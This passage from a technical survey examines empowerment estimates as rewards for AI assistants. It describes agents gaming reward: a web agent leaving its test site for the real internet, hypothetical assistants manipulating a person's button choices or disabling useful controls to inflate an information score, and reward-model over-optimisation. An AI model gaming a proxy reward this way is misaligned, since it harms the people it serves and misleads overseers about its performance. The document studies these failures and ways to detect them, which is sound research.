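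The estimate is meant to evaluate language-model agents without anyone having to write tasks. Song and colleagues ran four models on WebArena, which consists of copies of real websites. In three of the four kinds of site, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with task reward. In online shopping there was no correlation. They think this is because the shopping tasks depended on reasoning about prices rather than getting around the site.

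They also tested measures of spread on τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests by calling software tools. The entropy of the states an agent visited had a correlation of −0.71 with reward, because weaker models made more varied calls. EELMA's empowerment estimate had a correlation of +0.71. This is probably the most direct evidence that leaving out H(S′ | A) does harm outside toy examples.

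EELMA's estimate was also misleading in some cases. On the copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, and its estimate was high although it failed the tasks. Song and colleagues write that this "artificially inflates" the estimate. In the retail part of τ-bench, the smallest models had the highest estimates because they invented tool calls, each of which produced its own error message. By the definitions used here, both cases look more like objective gaps than inflation, because the agent's actions did determine which page or error message appeared, and an exact calculation would also have counted that influence.

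A more obvious measurement error appeared when an agent had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration page. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The quantity being estimated cannot be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to the contrastive approximation.

Some of the correlations with reward are based on very few models. In the airline part of τ-bench, the estimate ranked three models in the same order as their reward, which would happen by chance one time in six. More importantly, as in the small games, nobody had trained these agents to raise the estimate. An agent that is good at ordinary tasks usually has more influence over the website. But training on the estimate would reward influence whether or not the agent was competent, and the Qwen runs show one easy way to gain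 influence. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage "metric gaming", and recommend using the estimate only alongside measures of task success and explicit safety checks.

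## What happens when the policy and the estimator are trained together

Training an assistant on an empowerment estimate moves its policy towards whatever the estimator scores highly. The designer usually keeps refitting the estimator to the resulting behaviour, so a situation that the estimator overrates should lose its advantage once the estimator has enough data from it. This is the main reason to hope that inflation corrects itself.

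### One round of training

In each round of ESR, the training program refits the networks to the replay buffer, then shifts the assistant's policy towards behaviour that the networks score highly. The updated policy may produce episodes quite unlike the earlier ones, but until the next refit, its reward comes from networks trained only on the earlier behaviour. Myers and colleagues give the buffer size and the number of updates per round only in their code.

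A lower bound computed on the old episodes can be valid without giving any information about the person's influence under the new policy. Recomputing a decoder bound or an InfoNCE estimate on episodes from the new policy solves this, at least when the probabilities of the person's actions are known. Recomputing the ESR reward does not give the same guarantee, because the reward is a difference between raw scores.

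Suppose all eight buttons work and the person presses button 3 half the time, dividing her other presses equally among the rest, which gives her 2.40 bits. Each button always lights its own lamp, so the ideal reward for a press is the logarithm of 1 divided by that button's share of the presses in the networks' data. This reward is 1 bit for button 3 and 3.81 bits for any other button. The assistant can highlight a button, and she then presses it 93% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The networks do not receive the highlight as an input.

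| Round | What the assistant does | Networks' data | Average reward (bits) | True information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | round 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 2 | highlights button 5 | round 1 | 3.78 | 0.56 |
| 3 | highlights button 5 | round 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | highlights button 2 | round 3 | 6.58 | 0.56 |

In round 2 the assistant gains reward by steering her to a button she rarely used. Refitting the networks removes all of the excess reward by round 3. But in the new data the other seven lamps hardly ever light, so the networks give those lamps very high scores, and the assistant gets even more reward by switching to one of them. The reward in round 4 is more than twice what any behaviour on this panel could earn if the estimate were accurate.

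### How old data and update rates change the reward

Keeping more old data would prevent the jump to 6.58 bits. But if the networks learn from the last eight rounds, and the assistant highlights a different button in each, every button has a share of 1/8 and every press earns 3 bits. Pooling the rounds makes the presses look random, but within each round they are still predictable, and the person's true information is still 0.56 bits.

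This follows from a general property of mutual information. If the panel stays fixed, a mixture of habits carries at least as much information as the habits do on average. If her habits stay the same and the assistant changes the wiring, the mixture of wirings carries at most as much information as the wirings do on average. Networks trained on eight wirings together, with no input identifying which one was in use, can estimate 0 bits even if each wiring gives her 3 bits. A replay buffer can therefore make the reward too high if the assistant has been changing how she behaves, and too low if it has been changing what her actions do. Belikov avoids the problem by fitting the decoder only to samples from the current policy.

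A large buffer also delays corrections. Suppose it holds a million presses, all from before the first highlight, and each round replaces 10,000 of them. After ten rounds, highlighting button 5 still earns 2.73 bits, compared with 2.45 for leaving her alone. Leaving her alone earns more than highlighting button 5 only after about 14 rounds, and by then highlighting some other button earns more than either.

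The number of estimator updates per policy update has a similar effect. Suppose a reward starts 3.2 bits too high and each estimator update removes a tenth of the remaining error. Summed over the policy updates in training, the error is 32 bits with one estimator update per policy update and 4.9 bits with ten. However, more updates on the same data also make it easier for the estimator to memorise that data, so the supply of fresh episodes limits how much a designer can speed up the correction.

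### Why retraining might remove inflation

Suppose the policy has stopped changing, the buffer contains only episodes from that policy, and the networks fit those episodes as well as possible. If the networks are also flexible enough and can observe everything relevant, the reward for the current behaviour equals the true information. The assistant then can't keep earning reward for a situation merely because the estimator once overrated it.

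There is also an argument that training should settle when an agent maximises its own empowerment. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy and its decoder as players in a cooperative game. The policy makes its behaviour easier to decode, and the decoder gets better at decoding it. Both steps raise the same estimate, which never exceeds the true information. If every step were exact, the estimate could only rise until it levelled off, so training could not cycle.

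This argument doesn't apply to an assistant, because errors in φ′ (the ESR network without the person's action), or in a decoder method's model of the person, raise the estimate. Refitting φ′ therefore lowers the estimate that the policy is trained to raise, and the updates to the policy and φ′ can cycle indefinitely, as in the table.

Giving the networks the right inputs could end the cycle. If φ′ receives the highlight, as it does in ESR when highlighting is the assistant's own current action, it can learn that the highlighted lamp usually lights. Its errors then shrink for all eight buttons at once, including those the assistant has never highlighted. Refitting therefore ends the cycle if the correction generalises to situations the assistant has not yet tried. Otherwise, the assistant moves on to one of those situations.

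### What retraining leaves in place

The delay matters most when the assistant's actions are hard to undo. An assistant that earns an inflated reward for one round may have cut a wire or taught the person a habit by the time the networks adjust. The reward will then be correct, but the panel will be permanently worse. A designer who stops training while the reward is high may also release a policy that the next refit would have corrected.

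Some errors do not shrink with more data. If an assistant has turned its camera away from the screen, its networks are already exactly right on the data it collects, so more of that data will not correct the error. A Gaussian decoder has a single peak, so it will misrepresent two routes round a table however many times the designer refits it.

Joint training can leave errors uncorrected in situations that the policy avoids. An overrated room attracts visits, which provide the data to correct its estimate, but an underrated room gets few visits, so its estimate stays low. For example, after the robot moved a person from the eight-button room to the four-button one, retraining on data from the new room would never reveal that the decoder had underrated the old one. Training could settle there, with a reward that is exactly right for her current room, even though she has lost half of her buttons.

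### Skill learning: rewards that are too low

Experiments by Strouse and colleagues show this effect clearly, though for an agent's own skills rather than a person's empowerment. Their agent learns much like that of Gregor and colleagues, but with randomly drawn skill labels in place of options. It too receives little reward in unfamiliar states, because the decoder predicts the labels poorly there. Strouse and colleagues call this pessimistic exploration.

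The experiment used a gridworld with four rooms and 104 cells. The agent had 128 skill labels and 20 steps per episode, enough to end in any of 103 cells. The number of skills was calculated as 2 to the power of the average reward in bits. Agents trained on the ordinary reward never exceeded 30 skills and barely left the first room.

Their remedy, DISDAIN, trains several decoders and rewards the agent for reaching states where they disagree. The bonus is the entropy of the decoders' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two decoders are each certain of a different skill, the averaged prediction has 1 bit of entropy and the separate predictions have none, so the bonus is 1 bit. If both make the same uncertain prediction, the bonus is zero. With the bonus, agents explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, and the best runs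 reached about 90. Training the extra decoders without the bonus helped only slightly.

DISDAIN increased the number of skills in 52 of 57 Atari games, with 64 skill labels and three runs per game, while a standard bonus for novel observations did so in 28. Strouse and colleagues suggest that the standard bonus was designed for tasks with a fixed reward, whereas here the reward changes whenever the decoder does.

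The number of skills in these results is the decoder's own estimate. As a separate test, Strouse and colleagues used the decoder to predict which skill would lead to each cell, ran that skill and checked whether the agent arrived. Agents with more skills succeeded more often, so the gain was real, at least in the gridworld.

A disagreement bonus would give an assistant a reason to let a person try unfamiliar options, but the reward would no longer be guaranteed to stay below the true information. In the gridworld, the weight on the bonus was 10, so two decoders that were certain of different skills would add 10 bits, more than the 7 bits that 128 labels can carry. In the experiments the bonus faded as the decoders came to agree, which should happen if they keep receiving data. According to *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023), it can fade too soon, because the first skills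 to reach a new state use up the bonus before the others arrive. Easily reached states also accumulate in the replay buffer, so the decoders agree about them and skills stuck in those states get no incentive to leave.

Early in training, the decoder can also be uninformative about states it has seen often. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) describes a "dead loop" in which all skills still look alike, so the decoder cannot tell them apart, and the reward therefore does not push the policy to make them different.

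One detail of the DISDAIN training could instead cause inflation. Strouse and colleagues replaced negative rewards with zero, which they found generally helpful. An earlier version of their paper claimed that this made the lower bound tighter, but they later withdrew the claim. It would be true if they clipped the average reward, but they clip each reward separately. Suppose a panel has two buttons that do nothing, the person presses each half the time, and the decoder always gives the left button a probability of 3/4. A left press gives a reward of 0.58 bits and a right press −1 bit, so the average is −0.21, below the true value of zero. After clipping, the average is +0.29 bits. An assistant trained on the clipped reward would therefore gain from moving the person to this panel from one where the reward is zero.

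### What happens as the number of skills grows

*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduces VALOR, a method that trains a policy and a decoder without a replay buffer. Each round, VALOR collects a fresh batch of trajectories, updates the policy using the current decoder's scores and updates the decoder on the same batch. If the program computes the scores before it updates the decoder, as the paper's template suggests, the decoder never scores trajectories it has already trained on. That removes one source of overestimates, and the decoder is at most one round out of date.

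Training still worked poorly with many skills. When each run used a fixed number of labels, from 8 to 64, learning was harder with more labels, even with very large batches. Achiam and colleagues therefore started with few labels and multiplied the number by about 1.5 whenever the decoder gave the correct label a probability of about 0.86. The decoder's performance dropped after each increase and then recovered. This schedule made training faster and more stable. In a simple environment where the agent controls a moving point, it produced hundreds of skills that the decoder could tell apart.

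They warn that the agent may not have learned hundreds of new behaviours and might only be dividing its existing behaviour into finer categories. In that case the information is real but possibly trivial. They also found that a larger decoder overfits more easily to differences too small to detect. An exact calculation would also count these differences if they recur in fresh trajectories. Otherwise, the estimate is too high on the trajectories the decoder learned from. In a simulated toddler whose state is described by 335 numbers, the method had learned only 40 skills after 15,000 rounds, and the movements were very unnatural.

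Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, criticise variational estimates of empowerment as often biased, unstable in training and dependent on many samples. A typical variational method simultaneously trains one network to control the agent, another to choose the actions used for measuring empowerment, and a decoder. Zhao and colleagues instead use learned encoders to turn observations and actions into a form in which a linear-Gaussian model of the channel should hold, learn that model from samples, and calculate the capacity directly.

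Zhao and colleagues judge an estimator by whether it reproduces a known pattern, such as a pendulum having the highest empowerment when upright. They report that estimates from the variational methods converged to the correct pattern in simple systems but not in more complicated ones. This is evidence that these methods can rank states wrongly, which is the kind of error that matters most for a reward, but the experiments measured an agent's own empowerment rather than a human's. They call their own estimator unbiased, but that is true only to the extent that the learned linear model describes the system.

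### A language model as its own critic

In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) train a language model with a contrastive objective to make it follow written principles, rather than to empower anyone. Another language model writes principles, such as one that asks for harmless answers, and their opposites. The method, SAMI, combines these into short "constitutions". The model being trained answers a question under several constitutions, and an InfoNCE loss rewards it when each answer is much more probable under its own constitution than under the others. The loss also compares the probabilities of the different answers under the same constitution.

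The model's own probabilities serve as the critic here, so there is no separate critic that can fall behind the policy. But the data can still be out of date, because in each round the previous round's model writes the answers while the model in training assigns the probabilities. Raising the bound on those answers does not guarantee that the new model's own answers will carry more information about the constitution or be readable.

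Fränken and colleagues report that optimising the objective too far can produce "gibberish". They guard against it by making few updates in the early rounds and starting every round from the original pretrained model. They considered a penalty on changes in the model's behaviour, but it made the algorithm more complex and did not help in initial tests. They do not report how often gibberish occurred or how high the estimate was when it did. Gibberish need not mean that the estimate was inflated, because a model that wrote a different nonsense string for each constitution would make the constitution easy to identify, so the true information would be high as well.

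With the guard in place, the bound started at 1.27 on helpfulness questions and 1.91 on harmlessness questions, and rose over three rounds. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained Mistral-7B model's answers to the original model's in 66% and 77% of cases respectively, after a correction for length. Against a version of the model with ordinary instruction training, the win rates were 54% and 57%. The estimate and an independent measure of quality therefore improved together, at least under this limited amount of optimisation.

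A later paper, *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), provides less evidence about joint training. It applied SAMI to Llama-3.1-8B, first using answers from the model being trained and then switching to answers from the stronger instruction-trained version. SAMI beat a standard method based on preference pairs 57.5% of the time at following principles. Changes in the policy can make inflation possible by affecting the data, but they could not do so here because another model wrote the answers.

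### The missing measurement

None of the studies described so far tracks the exact value of human empowerment alongside the estimate while the assistant trains, and there does not seem to be a published study that does. Myers and colleagues plotted a learning curve of the estimate alone, but they reduced the networks' output from 100 numbers to 3 for it, so the curve may not be typical of their other experiments. The claim that an assistant can inflate its estimate of a person's empowerment during training is therefore an inference from the formulas and worked examples. Nobody has observed this inflation directly or shown that retraining prevents it.

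Belikov derives one reason why accuracy before training is not enough. Suppose the critic compares each outcome with outcomes from the whole batch, rather than with outcomes from the same starting state. Its average score is then H(S′) − H(S′ | A, S), the variety of outcomes across the batch minus the uncertainty that remains once the state and action are known. All episodes in a batch share the first term, so an episode can raise its reward only by making its outcome more predictable. The policy may then settle in a few predictable states. Belikov concludes that a reward can rise with exploration under the current policy yet fail to increase exploration when an agent optimises it.

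Two results from other fields suggest what joint training might do, but both are comparisons, not evidence about empowerment.

The first is the over-optimisation of learned reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. They did not refit the proxies during optimisation, so their experiment resembles round 2 in the table and has no equivalent of round 3.

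Marklund and colleagues proved a related result in 2026. Under their conditions, making an objective safe for a very capable agent requires an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The theorems assume a fixed proxy, but limiting capability resembles the safeguard in SAMI, where a small number of updates also limits how far the policy can change.

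The other comparison comes from attempts to remove information. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to turn text into numbers that were useful for a task but hid attributes of the author, such as gender. An adversary network was trained to predict the attribute from these numbers, while the encoder was trained to prevent it. By the end, the adversary did no better than chance. But a new classifier, then trained on the finished encodings, recovered the attribute well above chance, so the encoder had learned to defeat that particular adversary without removing the information.

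Empowerment training maximises information, so an assistant would be rewarded for an estimate that is too high, whereas the adversary's estimate was too low. The cases also differ because the policy and its decoder are trained toward the same goal, but they are similar in that the policy and the model of the person are trained against each other. In both cases, the estimator's score at the end of training comes from a network that changed together with the system it was measuring. A new φ′, trained on the person's behaviour after the assistant's policy has stopped changing, might predict her much better than the old one did, which would mean the reward had been too high.

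## Information that is real but of no use to the person

Even if a designer fixed every estimation error described so far, so that the assistant maximised true mutual information, the person could still gain nothing, as when the assistant wired the dead buttons to flickers on a spare display. Two theoretical papers from 2026 work out how far information and usefulness can diverge. Experiments with agents that learn skills without a task suggest how this looks in practice.

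### What each link in the chain guarantees

The chain that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove rises from a floor set by attainment to capacity. Suppose the person has one of N goals, each equally likely, and succeeds with average probability p, where p is at least 1/N. The floor is then calculated as follows:

floor = log2 N − h(p) − (1 − p) × log2 (N − 1)

Here h(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The 0.60 bits for the half-dead panel came from this formula. The floor reaches log2 N only if she always succeeds.

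The next quantity up is goal revelation, the mutual information between her goal and everything that happens afterwards. Above that comes the directed information from her actions, which exceeds goal revelation by a definite amount:

information from her actions = goal revelation + information her actions still carry once her goal is known

The last term counts behaviour that her goal does not explain, such as experiments, slips and fidgeting. It is zero for a person who always acts the same way given the same goal and situation. All the information from her actions is then about what she wants, which is a good argument for preferring effective empowerment to capacity.

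### Nine bits of switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a small example to show a drawback of maximising capacity. A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to be in one of them. There is also a board of seven switches. At each of three steps, she can try a door, flip a switch or wait. A robot can either lock the doors and let the switches work, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

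With the doors locked, she can flip one of seven switches or change nothing at each of the three steps. These eight options are distinguishable, so the capacity is 3 × log2 8 = 9 bits. With the doors open, she can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. That makes 13 possible histories and a capacity of log2 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises capacity therefore locks the doors, so she never reaches her room and goal revelation is zero. With the doors open, she always reaches it, and goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals.

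The example would work with two switches instead of seven. Two would give 4.75 bits, which is enough for the robot to lock the doors, and the margin grows without limit as switches and steps increase. Ordinary surroundings probably contain far more things like the switches than things like the rooms. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

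The example counts against capacity, but less clearly against effective empowerment. Suppose a person who wants to get into a room keeps trying its door. If the door is locked, nothing changes and her actions carry no information, whereas with the doors open they carry 2 bits. A robot rewarded for her effective empowerment would therefore open the doors. But this result depends on how she reacts to being locked out. If she gives up on the doors and idly flips switches at random, her actions carry up to 9 bits, and the robot earns more reward by keeping the doors locked. The same problem arises if she is simulated as choosing uniformly among her twelve actions, which is how Yang and colleagues model a user. Her actions then carry 7.9 bits with the doors locked and 3.3 with them open.

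### Swapped wiring

Goal revelation has a different flaw as an objective. Although it is tied to what the person wants, it can stay high when she never gets it. In the second counterexample, she has one of two goals, and the interface brings about the one she pursues 90% of the time. The rest of the time it produces a failure that looks the same for both goals. The outcome therefore identifies her goal 90% of the time, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the assistant swaps the two outcomes, so that pursuing either goal produces the other, an observer who knows about the swap can still work out her goal 90% of the time. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, while her success rate falls from 90% to zero and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

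Mutual information depends on how differently the outcomes are distributed for different goals, but not on which distribution belongs to which goal, so any relabelling leaves it unchanged. Therefore, no formula based only on goal revelation can guarantee any success.

Swapping the wiring leaves the score unchanged, so an assistant has no reason to do it unless the swap also brings some small improvement. On the eight-button panel, correct wiring that misfires one time in ten gives 2.25 bits, while shifted wiring that never misfires gives 3 bits. An assistant that maximised information would choose the shifted panel, even though the person would never get the lamp whose button she presses.

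This result depends on the strong assumption that her behaviour stays fixed. A real person would notice that button 3 lights lamp 4 and start pressing button 2, so after a single swap she would need some time to relearn the panel. The harm would last only if the panel were rewired repeatedly or the interface were too large to relearn. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Reddy, Levine and Dragan made a one-step version of the point in 2022, about shuffled key bindings. As a remedy, Reddy and colleagues added a second information term to the objective, assuming that users give noisier commands while they are getting used to an unintuitive interface.

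### How often the measures disagree

Both counterexamples come from environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built to produce them. They disclose that a language model carried out the derivations and wrote the code, but the two examples are small enough to check by hand. To see what happens without such design, they also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each. The person has eight actions, each with random chances of leading to five outcomes. Any of the outcomes can be her goal, and she takes the action most likely to achieve it.

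The capacity averaged 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. Her goal starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so 1.82 bits remained after the outcome was observed. Of these, 1.69 came from chance in the outcomes. The other 0.14 came from cases where she would take the same action for two different goals, so no observer could tell the goals apart.

The same situation scored highest on both capacity and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which seems too harsh, because two random picks among 50 situations would agree 2% of the time. The situation with the most goal revelation was also, on average, at the 98th percentile for capacity. But the rank correlation between capacity and goal revelation (Kendall's τ) fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with four actions and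 three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

The way these environments are built rules out both problems, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say. Every outcome is something she might want, so there are no useless switches, and nothing is relabelled. The simulation therefore suggests that information is a fair guide to usefulness among situations that arise by accident, but it provides little evidence about an assistant that can search for or build unusual ones.

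### Empowerment and tasks nobody knows yet

Ji and colleagues take a different approach to usefulness. Their agent learns a set of skills from some starting state, then receives a randomly drawn reward for each state and picks the skill with the highest average reward. The draws are independent and normal with mean zero, so an agent with only one skill gets zero on average, and any average above zero comes from having a choice of skills.

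Their lower bound on adaptation guarantees that, with a finite number of states, this average is at least about half the mutual information (in nats) between the skill and the later state. When two skills lead with certainty to different states, the information is 1 bit (0.69 nats), the bound is 0.34 and the actual average is 0.80. The bound is tightest when the agent has strong control over a few outcomes, and it loosens as the number of outcomes grows.

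This is the best theoretical support for empowerment as a general objective. Like ESR's reward theorem, it requires that no state be more likely than any other to be valuable. It is also only a lower bound, so a state with more information can still be worse. Suppose a person at one starting point can reach either of two destinations with certainty, which is 1 bit. At another, they can choose among three destinations, reaching the chosen one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, which is 0.66 bits. If the value of each destination is a standard normal draw, the best choice is worth 0.56 on average from the first point and 0.59 from the second. Ji and colleagues use 77% instead of 80% and give the second example a larger spread of rewards. On a common scale, their version narrowly favours the first point, so the reversal does occur, but with slightly different numbers from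 theirs.

The theorem fails when states are continuous. Suppose a person's thermostat has 1,024 buttons, each of which sets a different temperature between 20.00 and 20.01 °C, and the sensor can tell them all apart. Her choice of button can then carry 10 bits. If a change of one degree is worth at most one unit to her, the best and worst buttons differ in value by at most 0.01 units. A thermostat with buttons for 16, 20 and 24 °C carries at most 1.58 bits, so an assistant that maximises information would replace it with the first one. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that an environment can contain any number of distinguishable skills within an arbitrarily small region, and that all of them have nearly the same value under any reward that changes gradually with distance.

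If the sensor reported only whole degrees, all 1,024 settings would give a reading of 20, and the information would fall from 10 bits to zero. The amount of information in a continuous world therefore depends partly on the resolution of the measurement.

Uneven rewards break the guarantee even with finitely many states. Ji and colleagues construct a case in which the skills can carry any amount of information, yet choosing between them is worth nothing. For example, a person may be able to light a lamp in any of a thousand colours but care only that it is lit. She loses nothing by having the extra colours, but she is harmed when an assistant gives up something she does care about to get her more of them, as the robot in the hub did with the doors. People's goals are very uneven, so evenness of rewards is the condition that an assistant's user is least likely to meet.

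### Skills that barely move

Nobody has yet trained an assistant and found that it gives people useless switches. The nearest evidence comes from agents that maximise the mutual information between their own skill labels and the states they reach. These agents face the problem of useless distinctions, but not the swapped-wiring problem, because they can attach any label to any behaviour.

*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that information objectives tend to prefer "static skills with limited state variations". *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) explains that the objective contains no incentive to explore further. With 16 equally likely skills, the agent can get at most 4 bits. A robot can get all 4 by holding 16 slightly different postures, if the decoder can tell them apart, and it would get no more by walking in 16 directions.

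*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) traces this to the definition of mutual information, which compares probabilities and ignores distance. It replaces mutual information with a measure that includes distance, counted as the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. The agent learns a map of its environment on which neighbouring states are at most one unit apart. Each skill is a direction on the map, and the reward at each step is how far the agent moved in that direction. Two skills that lean a robot left or right have the same mutual information, 1 bit, as two that walk it 50 steps east or west. Under *METRA*, each leaning skill earns a total reward of at most 1, because leaning takes one step, while each walking skill can earn up to 50.

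In five simulated environments, METRA's skills covered the most ground in most comparisons with other skill-learning methods. From camera images alone, it was the only one of 12 methods that learned to move a four-legged and a humanoid robot around. Two purely information-based methods, DIAYN and DADS, explored little, and so did CIC, which adds an exploration bonus.

These results fit the explanation but do not rule out others. Strouse and colleagues had attributed the same limited exploration to the decoder, which underrates places it has not seen, and their disagreement bonus helped a great deal. In the first explanation, the true information was already as high as it could go, while in theirs, the agent never found out how high it could go. Both may be true in a large environment. Telling them apart would require the exact information for each set of skills, which the METRA experiments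 did not measure.

### The reply, and what it concedes

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA is closer to an information method than it looks. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) METRA's code enforces the one-unit limit only on average over all neighbouring pairs. After a long training run, the average squared distance was 0.99, but individual pairs varied widely. Under this looser limit, the rule for learning the map is approximately a contrastive lower bound on mutual information. When Zheng and colleagues replaced this rule with the contrastive bound, a simulated four-legged robot covered as much ground as before.

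They then built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which learns its map from the contrastive bound. On six tasks, with ten runs each, CSF did about as well as METRA, a little better on some and a little worse on others. So an information bound can train a network that supports wide-ranging skills.

CSF trains its map on the whole contrastive bound, but it rewards the policy with only the real pair's score and leaves out the normalising term. When Zheng and colleagues rewarded the policy with the whole bound, the usual way to maximise information, CSF failed to discover skills. They conclude that maximising mutual information may not be enough to produce diverse behaviour.

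A calculation with two opposite skills shows why the missing term matters. If each skill moves the agent a distance L on the map, the first part of the bound is L, but the whole bound is L − ln cosh L, which levels off at 1 bit as L grows.

| Distance moved on the map | First part alone (nats) | Whole bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The reward that works is a critic's raw score, which can exceed the true information by any amount. That would be a flaw in an estimator, but it is what makes the robot walk. The form of the critic mattered just as much, since three other ways of scoring a transition ruined performance. Information-based methods can therefore match METRA, as long as the part of the reward that makes the agent travel is something other than information.

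### How this differs from inflation, and how the two combine

Inflation is a measurement error, so more data, a better critic or an exact calculation can expose it and often reduce it. In the hub with the locked doors, an exact calculation gives 9 bits, and so does a good estimator. The problem there shows up only when we measure whether the person gets what she wants.

In a real system the two faults would probably occur together, because an assistant can add useless information wherever the critic can most easily read it. Suppose the decoder on the eight-button panel recognises only four of the lamps, as in the earlier example, and the person presses buttons at random. The assistant can also use a corner of the display to print the number of each button she presses, which any decoder learns to read almost at once. The last column shows how often a press lights its own lamp.

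| Panel | True information (bits) | Estimate (bits) | Presses that light their lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight live | 3.0 | 1.5 | all |
| Four dead | 2.0 | 2.0 | half |
| Four dead, numbers printed | 3.0 | 3.0 | half |
| All eight dead, numbers printed | 3.0 | 3.0 | none |

The true information rises from the second panel to the third, so that change is an objective gap. From the first panel to the third, the estimate doubles while the true information stays the same, which is inflation. Once the numbers are on the display, the lamps add nothing to the score, so an assistant that is penalized at all for keeping the wires connected will let them all disconnect.

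Retraining the decoder until it recognises every lamp raises the first estimate to 3.0, which only makes the working panel tie with the dead one that has a printed record. Even a perfect estimator leaves the assistant indifferent between the two panels, so something other than the estimate has to break the tie.

One possible fix is to restrict what counts as the outcome. If the recorded state leaves out the corner of the display, the dead panel's estimated empowerment returns to zero. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* similarly notes that which robot skills count as distinct depends on the observations the decoder receives. Restricting the outcome works only for useless channels the designer can foresee. It also requires judging what matters to the person, and much of empowerment's appeal was that it avoided that judgement.

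Distance helps less than the skill-learning results might suggest. In the hub, entering a room moves the person one unit on a METRA-style map, but flipping three different switches can move her three, so the doors would stay locked. Using distance removes small distinctions but can leave large ones that are of no use to her.

A robot that maximises Heitzig and Potham's measure of attainment does open the doors, because the switches add nothing to the measure unless a goal on the list mentions them. The difficulty is then in choosing the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises attainment can game the choice of its own goal family, and they discuss this failure in a companion manuscript.

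## Checking an estimate and limiting what a policy can gain from it

A designer who trains an assistant on an estimate of human empowerment can test whether the estimate is right in the situations the assistant creates. The designer can also change the training so that the assistant gains less from a wrong estimate. Each method addresses only some faults.

### Exact values, and a limit that costs nothing

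A person who chooses among m actions at each of T steps can transmit at most T × log2 m bits through those actions, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note when they define capacity. Any average estimate above that limit is wrong. For example, when the assistant kept switching the highlighted button, its reward reached 6.58 bits on a panel where the limit is 3. This check catches only gross errors, because an estimate of 3 bits on a dead panel would still pass.

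In a small world, the designer can compare the estimate with exact values. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives the capacity, and the designer can calculate the mutual information between the person's actions and their outcomes from the table of outcomes and her actual action probabilities. The mutual information matters more for detecting inflation, because if she always presses the button that the assistant labels "recommended", it is zero even though the estimate and the capacity can both be 3 bits.

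Ruiz-Serra and colleagues checked 150 of their capacities against an independent solver, and the results agreed to about one ten-billionth of a bit. The size of the world and the realism of the simulated person limit the method. It also doesn't measure whether the information is useful to her.

### A new critic on new data

In larger worlds, the designer can stop training the assistant, record new episodes and train a new estimator on them from scratch. The new estimator has not adapted together with the policy. The text encoders' adversaries had adapted together with the encoders, so they missed information that a new classifier found. In the highlighting example, networks trained on fresh episodes would give 0.56 bits instead of 6.58. The designer should score them on separate episodes, because memorised noise would raise the result on the training episodes.

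How to interpret a disagreement between the old and new estimates depends on the estimator. If both are valid lower bounds for the same behaviour, the higher is closer to the truth. If the estimate is a difference of two scores, as in ESR, the new one could be lower because the new φ′ predicts the person better or because the new φ is worse. To tell which, the designer would need to check the prediction errors of φ and φ′ separately.

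A new critic is also subject to the faults of the formula used with it. On the 8-bit data where InfoNCE had levelled off at its ceiling, Abdelaleem and colleagues found that SMILE greatly overestimated as the dataset grew. They advise running both and treating a large disagreement as a warning. In that case they recommend a variant of SMILE whose networks turn each input into a random list of numbers, with a penalty when the distribution of those numbers departs from a standard Gaussian. This variant's estimates stayed close to 8 bits, but their tests used fixed datasets that no policy was trying to influence.

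A new critic also misses the effect of turning a camera away from the screen, unless the critic is trained on a separate, complete record of the environment. Even then, it does not detect useless information.

### Tests that need no true value

Song and Ermon propose testing an estimate against three properties of mutual information. The estimate should be zero when the variables are independent. Processing a variable, such as by blurring an image, should never raise the estimate. Two independent copies of a situation should give twice the estimate of one copy.

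The tests used handwritten digits and small colour photographs. In the first, the estimator compared an image with its own top rows, so the estimate should be zero when no rows are visible and rise as more are shown. The second added a duplicate of the image and a smaller part of the same rows, which should leave the estimate unchanged. The third used two unrelated images, which should double the estimate.

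No estimator passed all three:

| Estimator | Independence | Processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | passed | passed | failed |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed |
| MINE | passed | failed on the digits | failed |
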